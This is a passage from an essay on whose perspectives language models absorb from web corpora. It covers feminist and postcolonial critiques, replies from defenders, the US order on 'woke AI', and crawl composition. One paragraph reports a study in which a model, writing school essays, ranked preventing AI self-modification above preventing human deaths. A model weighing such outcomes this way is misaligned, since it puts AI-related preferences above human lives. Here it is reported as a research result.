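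All four models gave the same wrong answer on 172 questions. If each had erred at random at its own rate, this would have happened about five times. In 137 of the 172 cases, they said a script had a feature that it lacks according to the database. Religion accounted for 75 of these, including the Thaana script of the Maldives, which all four models called religious and Fukui considers administrative. Fukui's explanation, which is close to Said's, is that the web has plenty of text about the sacred uses of Hebrew or Arabic and very little about the everyday uses of lesser-known scripts, so a model treats an unfamiliar non-Western script as sacred. Without the religion questions, 97 shared errors remain, and wrong yeses still outnumber wrong noes by 62 to 35.

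Fukui also compared the models by which kinds of question misled them most. On a scale where 1 means an identical ranking, pairs of models scored between 0.86 and 0.95 for wrong "yes" answers and between 0.90 and 0.98 for wrong "no" answers. Leaving out religion barely changed the averages. Rankings of how well each model handled different scripts were much less similar (0.37 to 0.58). Because four companies had built the models separately, Fukui infers that the bias lies in the written record, "the sedimented output of five centuries of who could write about whom".

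These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Before comparing the models, Fukui subtracted from each error rate the rate that guessing would produce. For wrong yes answers, that rate is the share of scripts with the feature, which is the same for every model. Suppose that 10 percent of scripts have one feature and 80 percent have another. Model A's rate of wrong yes answers is 10 percent for the rarer feature and 20 percent for the more common one, and model B's rates are the reverse, so the models differ on which feature is harder. After the subtraction, A scores 0 and −60 and B scores +10 and −70, which makes the rarer feature look harder for both. Fukui reports that the raw error rates match less closely, as one would expect if the subtraction creates part of the agreement.

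The answer key is a bigger problem. Fukui built it with help from a language model and concedes that the religion answers are debatable, since scribes copied Buddhist scriptures in Mongolian and Manchu. But of the 29 shared errors that Fukui lists as examples, at least six look like correct answers. The key lists Arabic and Japanese hiragana as having no diacritics (small marks added to letters), but both have them. It marks hieratic and demotic, two ancient Egyptian scripts, as not written from right to left, though they were. It also marks two scripts as not pictographic in origin when they were: Proto-Sinaitic, whose letters began as pictures, and Bamum, which King Njoya first devised in the 1890s, in what is now Cameroon, as a large set of picture signs. Wherever the key is wrong, four accurate models will all give the same answer, and it will be counted as a shared error.

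Even if most of the 172 errors are real, overlapping corpora would explain them equally well. The four companies probably trained on many of the same pages, including Wikipedia's, and there may be only a handful of pages about an obscure script. If one encyclopedia article gets such a script wrong, all four models may repeat the mistake, regardless of colonial history. Fukui says that the models draw on the same web, and takes this as support for the argument. But the models would agree whether the cause was a few shared pages or a whole record written by outsiders, so we can't tell from their agreement which is responsible.

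The two explanations make different predictions about where errors should occur. If outsiders' descriptions cause the errors, models should do worst on scripts that foreigners have written about a lot and their own users have written about very little, and users' pages should contradict foreigners' pages. Fukui gives examples that fit, but no error rates for scripts with and without a colonial past. The list of shared errors also includes errors about Morse code and the Shavian alphabet (a twentieth-century invention for writing English), neither of which any empire suppressed.

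## The feminist critique

Quijano and Said objected to Europeans who studied everyone else and left themselves out of the account. In the 1980s, feminist philosophers of science made a similar objection to scientists in general, who wrote as though they had no sex, class or country. These philosophers argued that all knowledge is situated, meaning that people produce it from some social position. Their argument applies to any corpus whose makers present it as text in general, even if none of its pages are misogynistic.

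### The view from nowhere

The term comes from Donna Haraway, a historian of science who trained as a biologist. In *Situated Knowledges*, Haraway (1988) attacked what she called "the god trick of seeing everything from nowhere". One of her examples is a book for the National Geographic Society's hundredth anniversary, with chapters on outer space and the inside of the body. Its colour pictures let readers feel they are looking at the thing itself, but someone had chosen the instruments and colours, and the makers had assembled the images of planets from digital signals and those of cells from laser and electron-microscope readings.

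Haraway wants faithful accounts of a real world, and she doesn't conclude that the pictures are false. She thinks people can give faithful accounts only if they acknowledge the position they are seeing from. She calls a claim presented as if from no particular position irresponsible, meaning that nobody can hold the person who made it to account.

A web corpus resembles those pictures. Olmo 3's 3.15 billion pages are what remained after a crawler favoured well-linked sites and filters discarded most of what it found, though they may look like "the web". Olmo 3's developers did much of what Haraway asks by publishing these steps, unlike companies that keep theirs secret. Training then hides each writer's position. A forum reader can see that some advice about night shifts comes from a nurse in Leeds, but a model that learned from the post can give the same advice without any sign of who wrote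 it or where.

Including everyone would not solve the problem, because even a corpus with every group in exact proportion would depend on somebody's list of groups, which its makers would still have to defend. In *Pressing Matters*, a philosophical paper on language models, Ramsoomair (2025) says that feminists of this school want a "view from everywhere". Haraway rejects that as well. She describes relativism, which treats every position as equally good, as a way of "being nowhere while claiming to be everywhere equally".

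### Starting from the margins

Standpoint theorists add that some social positions are better starting points for research than others. Harding (1993), in *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology*, traces this idea to Hegel, who argued that the relation between master and slave is easier to understand from the slave's side, and to Marx, who argued the same about workers. Harding argues that the daily activities of people at the top of a society limit what they can notice, and that researchers who start from the lives of people at the bottom ask more critical questions.

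Harding takes an example from the sociologist Dorothy Smith. Women do most of the work of caring for other people's bodies and cleaning their homes, which frees men in the ruling groups to work with abstract ideas. The better women do this work, the less these men notice that it is work, and they come to see it as part of women's nature. A researcher who starts from women's daily lives will ask why the work falls to them and what that arrangement does for the economy and the state.

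In a corpus, this blindness would appear as an omission. Suppose a corpus contains ten thousand pages on how to run an office and three pages by office cleaners. A model trained on it might produce a detailed plan for an office move that omits the night cleaners. Nothing in the plan would be false or insulting, so a test that compares the model's statements about men and women would not detect the problem.

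Harding also explains why ordinary scientific checks miss prejudices that researchers share. When several teams repeat an experiment, the prejudices on which they differ tend to show up as differences in the results, but a prejudice common to all the teams affects every result in the same way. She therefore proposes "strong objectivity", which requires researchers to examine their own community's assumptions as critically as they examine their subject.

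Comparing models has the same limit. A disagreement between two models about caste may lead someone to investigate, but the comparison won't reveal an omission that both learned from the same pages. Fukui needed an outside answer key to count the errors that four models shared.

### Whether people at the margins know better

In standpoint theory, Harding writes, marginalised lives supply the problems for research but not the solutions, which may lie in the beliefs of the people who make policy. She denies that the theory treats oppressed people as right because they are oppressed. Nor does she think a researcher has to belong to the group, since Hegel was not a slave but analysed the master-slave relationship from the slave's perspective. Haraway warns against romanticising the view from below, which she calls "neither easily learned nor unproblematic".

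Ramsoomair, who draws on the philosopher Alison Wylie, describes the advantage as a skill. People who constantly have to compare the dominant account with their own experience get good at spotting where the two conflict. That skill does not itself produce truth, and nobody acquires it automatically by belonging to a group.

*Data Feminism* (2020), by Catherine D'Ignazio and Lauren Klein, describes a case that fits this modest reading. María Salguero was dissatisfied with Mexico's official records, so she began to collect press reports of women's murders and plot them on a public map. She asked her question because of what was happening to women, but she answered it by ordinary counting, which a sceptic can check.

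On this reading, a shortage of text by poor women gives reason to expect that a corpus leaves out some important questions, but not that adding their posts will make a model more accurate. A model trained to predict the posts learns to write like these women, whereas Harding wants someone to start from their lives and then investigate.

The theory also applies to itself. If people produce all knowledge from some social position, then Harding produced this thesis from hers, and a critic may ask why people in other positions should believe it. Harding accepts the premise, and even expects a more useful theory to replace her own one day. She also accepts that people in different positions believe different things, but she rejects the doctrine that all their beliefs are equally good. For example, the claim that women's wombs wander around their bodies when they study mathematics is false regardless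 of who makes it.

Where a belief comes from doesn't settle whether it is true, and this seems enough to keep the thesis from refuting itself. It is less clear how Harding can show that one account is "less partial and distorted" than another. She says that values which advance democracy have systematically produced better research, but this is a historical claim and needs evidence that someone who doesn't share those values could accept. She also remarks that relativism is a problem for dominant groups and not for feminists, but even if that is true, whether an objection is sound doesn't depend on who raises it.

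### Race and gender together

In *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw (1989) argued that feminists, too, had overlooked some women's experiences. She introduced intersectionality, the idea that forms of discrimination such as racism and sexism combine to produce effects that neither explains alone. Her first example is the lawsuit *DeGraffenreid v General Motors*.

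Five Black women sued General Motors over its seniority system. The company had hired no Black women before 1964, and all those it hired after 1970 lost their jobs when it laid off workers by seniority in a recession. The court saw no sex discrimination because the company had hired women, though white ones, before 1964. It dismissed the race claim and recommended that the women join another race case against the company. They replied that their complaint concerned race and sex together, but the court would not let them combine the two into what it called a "super-remedy".

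Crenshaw concludes that, under this approach, the law protected Black women only where their experience matched that of white women or Black men. White men who sue for "reverse discrimination" also combine race and sex, since the employer is hiring white women and Black men, but she found no court that had rejected their claims for that reason.

An audit of a corpus can repeat the court's mistake. Take an invented country where 14 percent of people are Black, the rest are white, and half of each group are women. A developer collects 1,000 biographies:

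| | Women | Men | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 | 140 | 140 |
| White | 500 | 360 | 860 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

The corpus's totals by race and by gender match the population's, but it includes no Black women. A proportionate corpus would include 70. Because the totals would be the same with any number of Black women from 0 to 140, an audit that reports race and gender separately can't detect the gap.

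The court also had a practical worry that recognising combinations would open a "Pandora's box" of new protected groups. Corpus builders face a similar problem, because two groups in each of seven social divisions make 128 combinations, many of which would contain too little text to measure. In *Moore v Hughes Helicopters*, another case Crenshaw discusses, the court refused to let a Black woman represent all women at the company, which left her with too small a sample to prove discrimination statistically.

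Crenshaw proposes starting with people who are disadvantaged in several ways at once. She thinks adding Black women to an existing framework leaves the framework unchanged, so 70 more biographies would not satisfy her. The communication scholar Marian Blanco Ruiz raises the same concern in her comments on a 2025 study of gender and age online. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Online images and texts portray women as less experienced than men* (2025), she says that algorithms learn from "a biased cultural archive" and asks for an analysis that includes race and class.

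Safiya Umoja Noble gave the best-known example from the web in *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018). When she searched Google for "black girls" around 2011, the first page of results was full of pornography. There were plenty of pages about Black girls, but they were not written by or for them. Google later changed the results. Noble argues that people treat a search engine as a neutral public library, although it is an advertising business whose rankings favour those with the money and skill to influence them. Today's corpus builders usually filter out pornography, which removes demeaning pages but doesn't add any written by Black girls.

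### Whom people believe, and what they can say

Miranda Fricker's *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) describes two ways of wronging people as knowers. One is testimonial injustice, in which a listener believes a speaker less because of prejudice. Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed's *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (2024) illustrates this with Flint, Michigan, where officials dismissed residents' complaints about discoloured, foul-smelling tap water until academics found dangerous levels of lead.

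Hermeneutical injustice occurs when a society lacks a concept for something that happens to a group, so the group's members struggle to explain it, sometimes even to themselves. Fricker's example is Carmita Wood, who left her job at Cornell University in the 1970s because a professor kept molesting her. She gave "personal" reasons on her claim for unemployment benefit, and she lost the claim. Women who had gathered to support her then settled on the name "sexual harassment" for what had happened.

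Later writers apply both ideas to models, sometimes loosely. *Equity Bias* (2026) says that testimonial injustice arises when models trained on dominant groups' data diminish marginalised voices. But Fricker's definition requires a listener who doubts a speaker, and if a corpus contains nothing by a group, there is no speaker to doubt. Kay and colleagues give a better account, in which the injustice occurs when users trust a fluent machine over the people it describes.

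Kay and colleagues' evidence for this is old and indirect. In early 2023, NewsGuard asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for false stories on 100 topics. GPT-3.5 supplied 80 and GPT-4 supplied all 100. One story denied that China was interning Uyghurs. Because the testers had requested falsehoods, the results show that the models were compliant, but reveal little about what they would have told someone who wanted the truth. Kay and colleagues also report that GPT-3.5 gave lower death tolls, on average, for a Turkish airstrike when asked in Turkish than when asked in Kurmanji, a Kurdish language. This is a better example because nobody had asked for a slanted answer.

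Ramsoomair applies the hermeneutical version to training data, arguing that a model can't detect gaps in shared concepts because it has only the text and no lived experience to compare it with. *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (2026) discusses Mollema's related idea of "generative hermeneutical erasure", in which a model interprets non-Western experience through Western concepts and erases the differences.

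Models can also introduce people to concepts they lack, once a few others have written those concepts down, and Kay and colleagues count this among their remedies. A woman who described Wood's situation to a chatbot today would very likely get the phrase "sexual harassment" in the first reply. A model trained only on text from before Wood's case would have had no name for her experience. Ramsoomair's argument is strongest for experiences like this, which hardly anyone has yet put into words.

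### "Doctor" and "woman doctor"

Linguists call a form marked when it carries something extra, as the plural "dogs" carries an *-s* that the unmarked "dog" lacks. *Marked Personas* (Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky, 2023) explains how scholars extended the idea to social groups. American writers, for example, often mention that a person is Black but seldom that a person is white. *Women modifiers*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, compares "woman doctor" with "junior doctor" because both sound like variants of the standard doctor, whom people assume to be male. Where people expect a woman, they label the man instead, as in "man nurse". Haraway had this in mind when she wrote of the "unmarked positions of Man and White", from which people observe everyone else without being observed themselves.

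Marking makes the frequency of something in text an unreliable guide to its frequency in the world. Suppose newspapers mention surgeons 1,000 times, and 300 of the mentions are of women. Reporters state the surgeon's sex in half the mentions of women and one in twenty mentions of men. That produces 150 "woman surgeons" and 35 "male surgeons", so counting these labels would suggest that 81 percent of surgeons are women. Counting pronouns can instead overstate the share of men, because some writers use "he" for a person whose sex they don't know.

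News coverage also misrepresents how often events happen, because it favors unusual ones. D'Ignazio and Klein recount how in 2014 the news site FiveThirtyEight charted kidnappings in Nigeria using a database compiled automatically from news stories. The chart counted news reports as kidnappings, although one notorious abduction can produce hundreds of stories.

Writing about disease may be an example of marking. *Seeds of Stereotypes* (2024) compared how often online text mentions race and gender near the names of diseases with the actual number of American patients. Words for women were too common near HIV/AIDS, which in the United States affects mostly men, and too rare near rheumatoid arthritis, which affects mostly women. One would expect this pattern if writers mention a patient's sex when it is surprising, though there are other possible explanations, such as articles about HIV in pregnancy.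 Marking also can't explain why the study found Hispanic patients under-represented for nearly every disease, since American writers don't treat Hispanic people as the default.

Bailey, Williams and Cimpian (2022), in *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men*, avoided the ambiguity of counting "he" by comparing the contexts in which words occur. They used word embeddings from Common Crawl's archive for May 2017. A word embedding is a list of numbers that represents the contexts in which a word occurs, so words that occur in similar contexts have similar lists. Words for people, such as "person" and "somebody", were closer to words for men than to words for women. The difference was medium-sized (0.465 standard deviations), well below the 1.24 that earlier research had found for the link between men and science.

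A second result fits the idea of a default even better. Words for men were about equally close to traits that people consider masculine and traits they consider feminine, while words for women were closer to the feminine traits. The texts apparently portray men as having all sorts of traits, but more often portray women as feminine.

Many languages, unlike English, require the word for a doctor or a baker to be grammatically masculine or feminine, so translating from English can show which gender a model defaults to. *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (2026) tested Llama 2, a Meta model from 2023, and TowerBase, a translation model built on it. When the English gave no clue to gender, both chose the masculine about 85 percent of the time. TowerInstruct, a version of TowerBase with further training on instructions, did so about 75 percent of the time. All three models are old,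 but the drop suggests that later training can weaken a default without removing it.

To look for defaults in how models describe people, Cheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both long superseded, write 2,700 self-descriptions of imaginary people. GPT-4 gave a white man pale skin that reddened in the sun, and an Asian woman almond-shaped eyes that held "the stories and secrets of my ancestry". A test that looked only for insults would miss these descriptions because they aren't hostile. The method can show how a model describes other groups, but it can't discover which group is the default, because the researcher has to choose one in advance. Cheng and colleagues chose white people and men based on earlier studies.

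The default gender of a character also changes with the character's job. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) gives examples from AI-written stories that had to begin with a nurse "and his partner" at the altar. In one, the man is a teacher and the nurse is his bride, Sarah.

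## Four replies to the critics

Defenders of language models have made four replies to the critics. One is that a story in which the nurse turns out to be the bride may just be a good guess, since most nurses are women. The four replies are not all consistent with each other. For example, someone who thinks web text gives a true picture of society can hardly also think that developers put the picture there.

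### Text as a mirror of society

The classic evidence that word associations can be facts comes from 2017, long before today's chatbots. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, tested GloVe, a set of word embeddings built from 840 billion tokens of Common Crawl text. GloVe can't write anything and consists only of a list of 300 numbers for each word. For each occupation w, they computed a score:

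s(w) = [ mean cos(w, a) − mean cos(w, b) ] / standard deviation of cos(w, x)

Here a stands for each word in a set of words for women, b for each word in a set of words for men, and x for each word in either set. The cosine (cos) measures how similar two lists of numbers are, so a positive score means the occupation's name appears in contexts more like those of the words for women than those of the words for men.

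They compared the scores of 50 occupations, which came from word patterns on web pages, with the percentage of women in each, using American government figures for 2015. The correlation was 0.90, where 1 would mean all the points fell on a rising straight line. For first names that both sexes use, the correlation with 1990 census figures was 0.84.

In a blog post about the result, Bryson (2017) called it a credible hypothesis that stereotypes are real-world regularities that society has decided to change. On this view, a model that links nurses with women has learned something true, and anyone who objects should try to change who becomes a nurse. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) found a similar match in newer systems, with a correlation of 0.89 between the share of men in generated pictures of 75 professions and men's share of those professions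 in global labour data.

A model that ignored group differences would also make mistakes. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) give the example of the American military draft, which applies to men but not to women. They tested ten models on 16,000 questions about when groups should be treated differently, and found that existing methods of reducing bias may backfire.

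But a model's output can correlate highly with the real figures and still be badly distorted. Suppose a model doubles every occupation's distance from an even split, so that a job in which 60 percent of workers are women comes out as 70 percent, and one with 30 percent comes out as 10 percent. The correlation with the real figures is still 1. Caliskan and colleagues' scores aren't percentages, so their study could not have detected this kind of exaggeration. The 13 image generators did amplify real imbalances, despite the correlation of 0.89.

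The accuracy argument would fail if models regularly exaggerated real differences in the direction of the stereotype, as the four models in *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) did when they made nearly every housekeeper Hispanic. It would fail more completely if the stereotypes had little connection with the facts, as *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) reports of models' guesses at how social groups see things.

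The argument also applies only to associations that can be checked against facts. GloVe placed European American names closer than African American names to pleasant words, with a difference of 1.41 standard deviations, and no statistic could make that association accurate. Caliskan and colleagues themselves distinguished associations that match the facts from problematic ones, such as this one, and morally neutral ones, such as a preference for flowers over insects.

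Bryson recalls being told that the study had "just proved prejudices are true". She counters that people strongly associate the left hand with bad things, although for centuries almost no one in Europe has believed that the left side of the body is bad. She suggests having AI systems learn from culture as it is and then follow explicit rules about what society accepts, much as a phone's keyboard does not complete certain words.

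Even accurate associations can have the effect the critics fear. In Harding's example, men come to see care work as part of women's nature because women do most of it. Correct statistics about who does the work would not undermine that belief, and might strengthen it.

### Many perspectives in one model

Another reply is that a model learns many outlooks and expresses whichever one the context calls for, so it's a mistake to speak of its outlook in the singular. Pretraining gives some reason to expect this. Suppose half of a corpus's posts about rent come from a tenants' forum, where 90 percent call rents too high, and half from a landlords' forum, where 10 percent do. A model that ignores the source can do no better than give "too high" a probability of 50 percent everywhere, for an average penalty of 1.00 bit. A model that uses clues to which forum a post comes from can reduce the average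 to 0.47 bits. Training therefore rewards a model for learning both outlooks and the clues that distinguish them.

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, tested whether finished chatbots behave this way, in response to two earlier studies. Kerche and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, to compare places 20.3 million times, and concluded that it systematically favours the Global North (roughly, the rich countries). Mazeika and colleagues argued that large models have stable value systems, including fixed rates at which they would trade lives in one country for lives in another.

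Trhlik and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Mistral Small 4, Qwen3-30B, and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and larger Llama-3.3-70B. Each model repeatedly chose between two countries from a set of 15. Four of the six questions were matters of taste, such as which country has better vibes or more beautiful people, and the other two concerned democracy and life expectancy. The model either received only the question or had to choose while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. The prompts never assigned a persona. With 20 repetitions of every pair in each order, each model answered 126,000 prompts.

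When the researchers compared these settings two at a time, the models' choices differed significantly in 37 percent of cases. To check that this wasn't just noise, they also tried rewording the question and changing the temperature for Llama-3.3-70B. Rewording made a significant difference in 10 percent of cases, and changing the temperature did so in 5 percent, about the rate expected by chance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to the setting and the small Llama model the least.

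In a second experiment, the models chose between 50 outcomes, such as preventing a death in a given region, receiving a million dollars or curing Alzheimer's disease. The researchers estimated how much each model valued each outcome and calculated the ratio of the values for every pair. For the median pair, the largest ratio across the five settings was 2.47 times the smallest. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions. It did so for two regions in the video blog setting and for none in the other three settings.

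These results are a problem for anyone who reports a model's values from one kind of prompt, although the overall ranking of the 50 outcomes hardly changed between settings, with an average correlation of 0.96. Every model leaned further towards the Global North than its own average when it received only the bare question, and further towards the Global South when the setting was a video blog. The bare question is the closest setting to the critics' main concern, which is what a model does when nobody has asked for a viewpoint. However, Mistral, Qwen and Claude favoured the Global South on matters of taste, which counts against the colonial critique.

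All five settings used English, and four were kinds of writing common on the web. A harder test would ask the model for the view of someone from a group that has written little of the web, such as Dalit labourers or Limbu speakers, and have members of that group judge the answers. If the model gave only an outsider's idea of that view, like the stock details that ChatGPT supplied for Srinagar, its range of perspectives would be much narrower than this reply requires.

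### The developers' part

Trhlik and colleagues think the range of perspectives comes from pretraining, because it appeared in models from companies in three countries. This is weak evidence, since all five models they tested had gone through post-training. Others argue that the outlook comes from post-training. President Trump's administration takes this view in its order on "woke AI", which blames developers' choices. AI companies also act as though post-training matters a great deal, whatever they believe about the web's influence.

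The case for this view is straightforward. A base model has no consistent manner of its own, and in post-training developers decide which one to give it. Anthropic, for example, has published some of the character traits that it uses in training Claude. One of them describes Claude's role as "to inform, not to guide personal development or challenge existing beliefs". That is a value, and no web page put it there. (A follower of Gramsci would say that a machine which avoids challenging existing beliefs is helping to maintain common sense.)

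Differences between companies' models also suggest that developers influence a model's outlook. In *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Mao and Cambria (2025) had versions of Qwen, DeepSeek, Gemini and GPT vote as United Nations delegates on 5,602 resolutions from 1946 to 2012. Qwen, DeepSeek and GPT agreed slightly with the United States, but the American delegation ranked 181st out of 200 in agreement with Gemini. If web text alone determined a model's outlook, we would expect models trained on much the same web to vote more alike. But the companies don't publish their corpora, and their quality filters may differ as much as their raters do.

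The clearest way to refute this reply would be to show that a base model already has the outlook and that post-training barely changes it. Open models let researchers make this comparison and also search the post-training data. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026), for instance, examines the 2.1 million example instructions and responses used for Olmo 3 to see whether their gender statistics explain the finished model's behaviour.

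If the reply is correct, the critics are wrong about the cause, but they may still be right that models favour dominant groups. Raters and developers have social positions too, and they are far fewer than the people who write the web. Developers also can't keep the web's influence out of post-training entirely, because language models trained on web text generate many of the examples.

### Liberal models and the order on "woke AI"

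The remaining reply is that models are biased, but not in the direction the critics claim. On this view, models favour the opinions of liberal, secular and university-educated people, while conservatives and religious believers find their outlook missing. Harrison (2025), writing for Stanford's business school, describes a study in which users overwhelmingly perceived a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models. Both Republicans and Democrats perceived it, so the result is harder to dismiss as partisan resentment, although users' perceptions are not a direct measure of slant.

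The reply became American policy on 23 July 2025, when President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14319, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). In it, Trump describes "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI) as one of the most "pervasive and destructive" ideologies that can distort AI. Its examples include an unnamed model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders in pictures, and another that asserted that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

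The order applies only to models that the federal government buys. These models must be "truth-seeking", which means putting accuracy first and acknowledging uncertainty, and ideologically neutral, without favouring "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A company can comply with the neutrality rule by disclosing its system prompt or other documentation. A company that breaks its contract may have to pay for the model's removal.

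Agencies have since put the order into practice unevenly. That December, the White House budget office (OMB) issued its guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). It restated the neutrality rule without the words "such as DEI" and gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Agencies may ask a company about its pretraining and post-training, its tests for bias, and any changes it made to satisfy foreign regulators. The guidance expires after two years unless OMB extends it. The Department of Energy (2026) passed the requirements on to its contracting staff in May.

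*GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, then issued a contract clause that drops the ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments". The clause, mandatory from 19 October 2026, instead requires companies to make "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity. But the government keeps the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and to suspend them at any time. By contrast, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes a memo of 20 October in which the Pentagon calls compliance with the White House's directives mandatory and supplies contract language for both principles.

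Lawyers and campaigners disagree about whether anyone could apply a neutrality rule fairly. In Will's *'Hallelujah'* (2026), Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, says the new wording reflects how unworkable the requirement is. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing models for bias but doesn't know what "unsolicited ideological content" means, and worries that officials could use the phrase to reject views they dislike. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks the shorter clause leaves less room for political abuse but still leaves some.

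OpenAI tried to define neutrality in a measurable way in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025). The company wrote roughly 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, with wording that ranged from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. One of its own models, GPT-5 thinking, graded the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing to answer without good reason. The two GPT-5 models, since replaced by newer ones, scored about 30 percent lower for bias than GPT-4o and o3. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias.

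That last figure sounds better than it is, because most responses have nothing to do with politics. If one response in a hundred did, the same figure would allow for bias in up to 1 percent of the political ones. OpenAI also wrote the standard and used its own model to grade the responses. More importantly for this dispute, the five faults don't distinguish answers that lean left from those that lean right, so the overall score can't show whether GPT-5 is liberal. The closest result is that strongly worded liberal questions made models less objective than strongly worded conservative ones did. Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* also reports that the company's researchers said the public probably perceives more bias than they found.

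The lean may be slight in ordinary tasks. Zhang and colleagues had their four models summarise 1,018 reports of political events from centrist outlets, then measured how closely each summary resembled left-leaning and right-leaning coverage of the same events. Most summaries were about equally close to both. Gemini's were further to the right than GPT's, but only by 0.14 standard deviations, and GPT's did not differ significantly from DeepSeek's or Qwen's.

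This reply would be weaker if models' opinions matched those of the general public, or if their liberal lean disappeared outside the issues that divide American parties. Stereotyped stories would not refute it, because the opinions a model expresses are separate from how it depicts people. Part of the disagreement between the critics and the administration may come from measuring one while making claims about the other.

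Both sides believe that models carry someone's values and present them as neutral, but they disagree about whose. The allowance for disclosure in Trump's order resembles Haraway's demand that people acknowledge the position they speak from. But the order also assumes that a neutral position exists and that a company can build a model that occupies it, which is what Haraway called the god trick. It counts Crenshaw's concept of intersectionality among the ideas that make a model biased. One part of the order forbids only judgments that developers encode intentionally, so it might not cover a prejudice that a model picked up from the web without anyone intending it.

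### The questions in dispute

The critics and their opponents disagree about six questions that evidence can help to answer:

- **Who is in the corpus?** The critics' argument starts from whose writing crawlers collect and whose the filters discard.
- **Do the period and culture of the text carry over to the model?** If a model can adopt any perspective, the age and origin of its corpus should matter less than the critics think.
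- **Does text mirror society or distort it?** A distortion could exaggerate real differences or invent them.
- **Which groups are affected?** The executive order is concerned with race and sex, and most American research has the same emphasis, so a model could pass those tests and still favour Brahmins.
- **Which stage of training matters?** The candidates are pretraining on web text and the later training that developers control more directly.
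- **Would a different corpus help?** It might change a model's defaults, but it would do little if post-training determines the outlook.

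## Whose writing is collected and whose the filters discard

Crawled pages rarely say who wrote them, so researchers rely on indirect signs, such as a page's language and spelling, the sites that link to it, or an "about me" page elsewhere on the same site. They can use these signs to test much of what Bender and colleagues argued in 2021 about who gets into a corpus, although they can learn more about writers' location and occupation than about their race or gender.

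### Languages

English accounts for 42.1 percent of Common Crawl's pages but only 18.5 percent of the world's speakers, according to Wilson, Mair and colleagues (2026), in *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI*. English is even more dominant in the datasets that developers share on Hugging Face, where it makes up 57 percent of the volume of text datasets. Multilingual datasets that include English make up another 30 percent.

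It is less clear how much of the imbalance comes from the web itself. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) gives English a share of 49.5 percent of websites in August 2026, which would make the crawl slightly less English than the web. But OBDILCI, an observatory of linguistic diversity on the internet, estimates that only about 20 percent of web pages are in English, with Chinese close behind at 19 percent. W3Techs counts sites and OBDILCI counts pages, and one site can have pages in several languages. If OBDILCI is right, English's share of Common Crawl is twice its share of the web, and the crawler causes much of the imbalance. One possible reason is that Chinese makes up only 2.8 percent of pages on the million most visited sites, according to OBDILCI, so a crawler that starts from well-known sites would miss most Chinese text.

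Common Crawl begins with the home pages of the 60 million top-ranked hosts and domains and follows links up to six steps away. It also adds addresses in 130 languages that the crawl covers poorly. Vaughan, an engineer at the organisation, reports that 67 people have contributed to a project that has added more than 4,700 non-English addresses since October 2024. Each address can lead the crawler to many more pages, but the project is small compared with an archive of 2.2 billion pages. The program that Common Crawl uses to label languages recognises only 160, so its statistics can't show how much text the archive holds in the thousands of others.

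### Small sites, governments and machines

Common Crawl favors well-linked sites, but most of its pages come from little-known ones. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl and sorted their domains into six tiers by the number and importance of the domains linking to them. The two lowest tiers contain 99 percent of domains and supplied 70.5 percent of the pages in August 2026. Sites in these tiers include those of a Swedish rabbit breeder, a dog-walking service in Louisville and an Elks Lodge in Florida. Common Crawl says this is partly because its crawler obeys site owners' restrictions and is meant to avoid overloading their servers, so it tends to take fewer pages from highly ranked domains than their rank would suggest.

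This weakens Bender and colleagues' argument about older people's blogs, since a poorly linked site can evidently get into the archive. But the typical site in the two lowest tiers supplied only 9 to 28 pages, and nobody can tell from the archive how many such sites the crawler never reached.

AI has also written or edited text on many of these pages. Visokay and colleagues estimate that about 24 percent of pages contained such text in August 2026. To estimate how often AI detectors raise false alarms, they used pages from before 2022, when there was hardly any AI text. The share was 27.5 percent in the lowest tier and 11.6 percent in the highest, so such text is most common on the small sites where one might hope to find people whom the large outlets ignore. It could also feed the loop that Zuckerman fears, in which models learn from other models' text, depending on how much of it developers'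 filters let through.

Governments also write part of the web. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which collects 118 million articles from state media, measured state media's share of FineWeb, an English corpus that Hugging Face filtered from Common Crawl. State media supplied 0.4 percent of FineWeb's pages from a 2013 crawl and 0.2 percent of those from a mid-2025 crawl. Government-controlled outlets' share of these state media pages rose from 39 percent to 93 percent.

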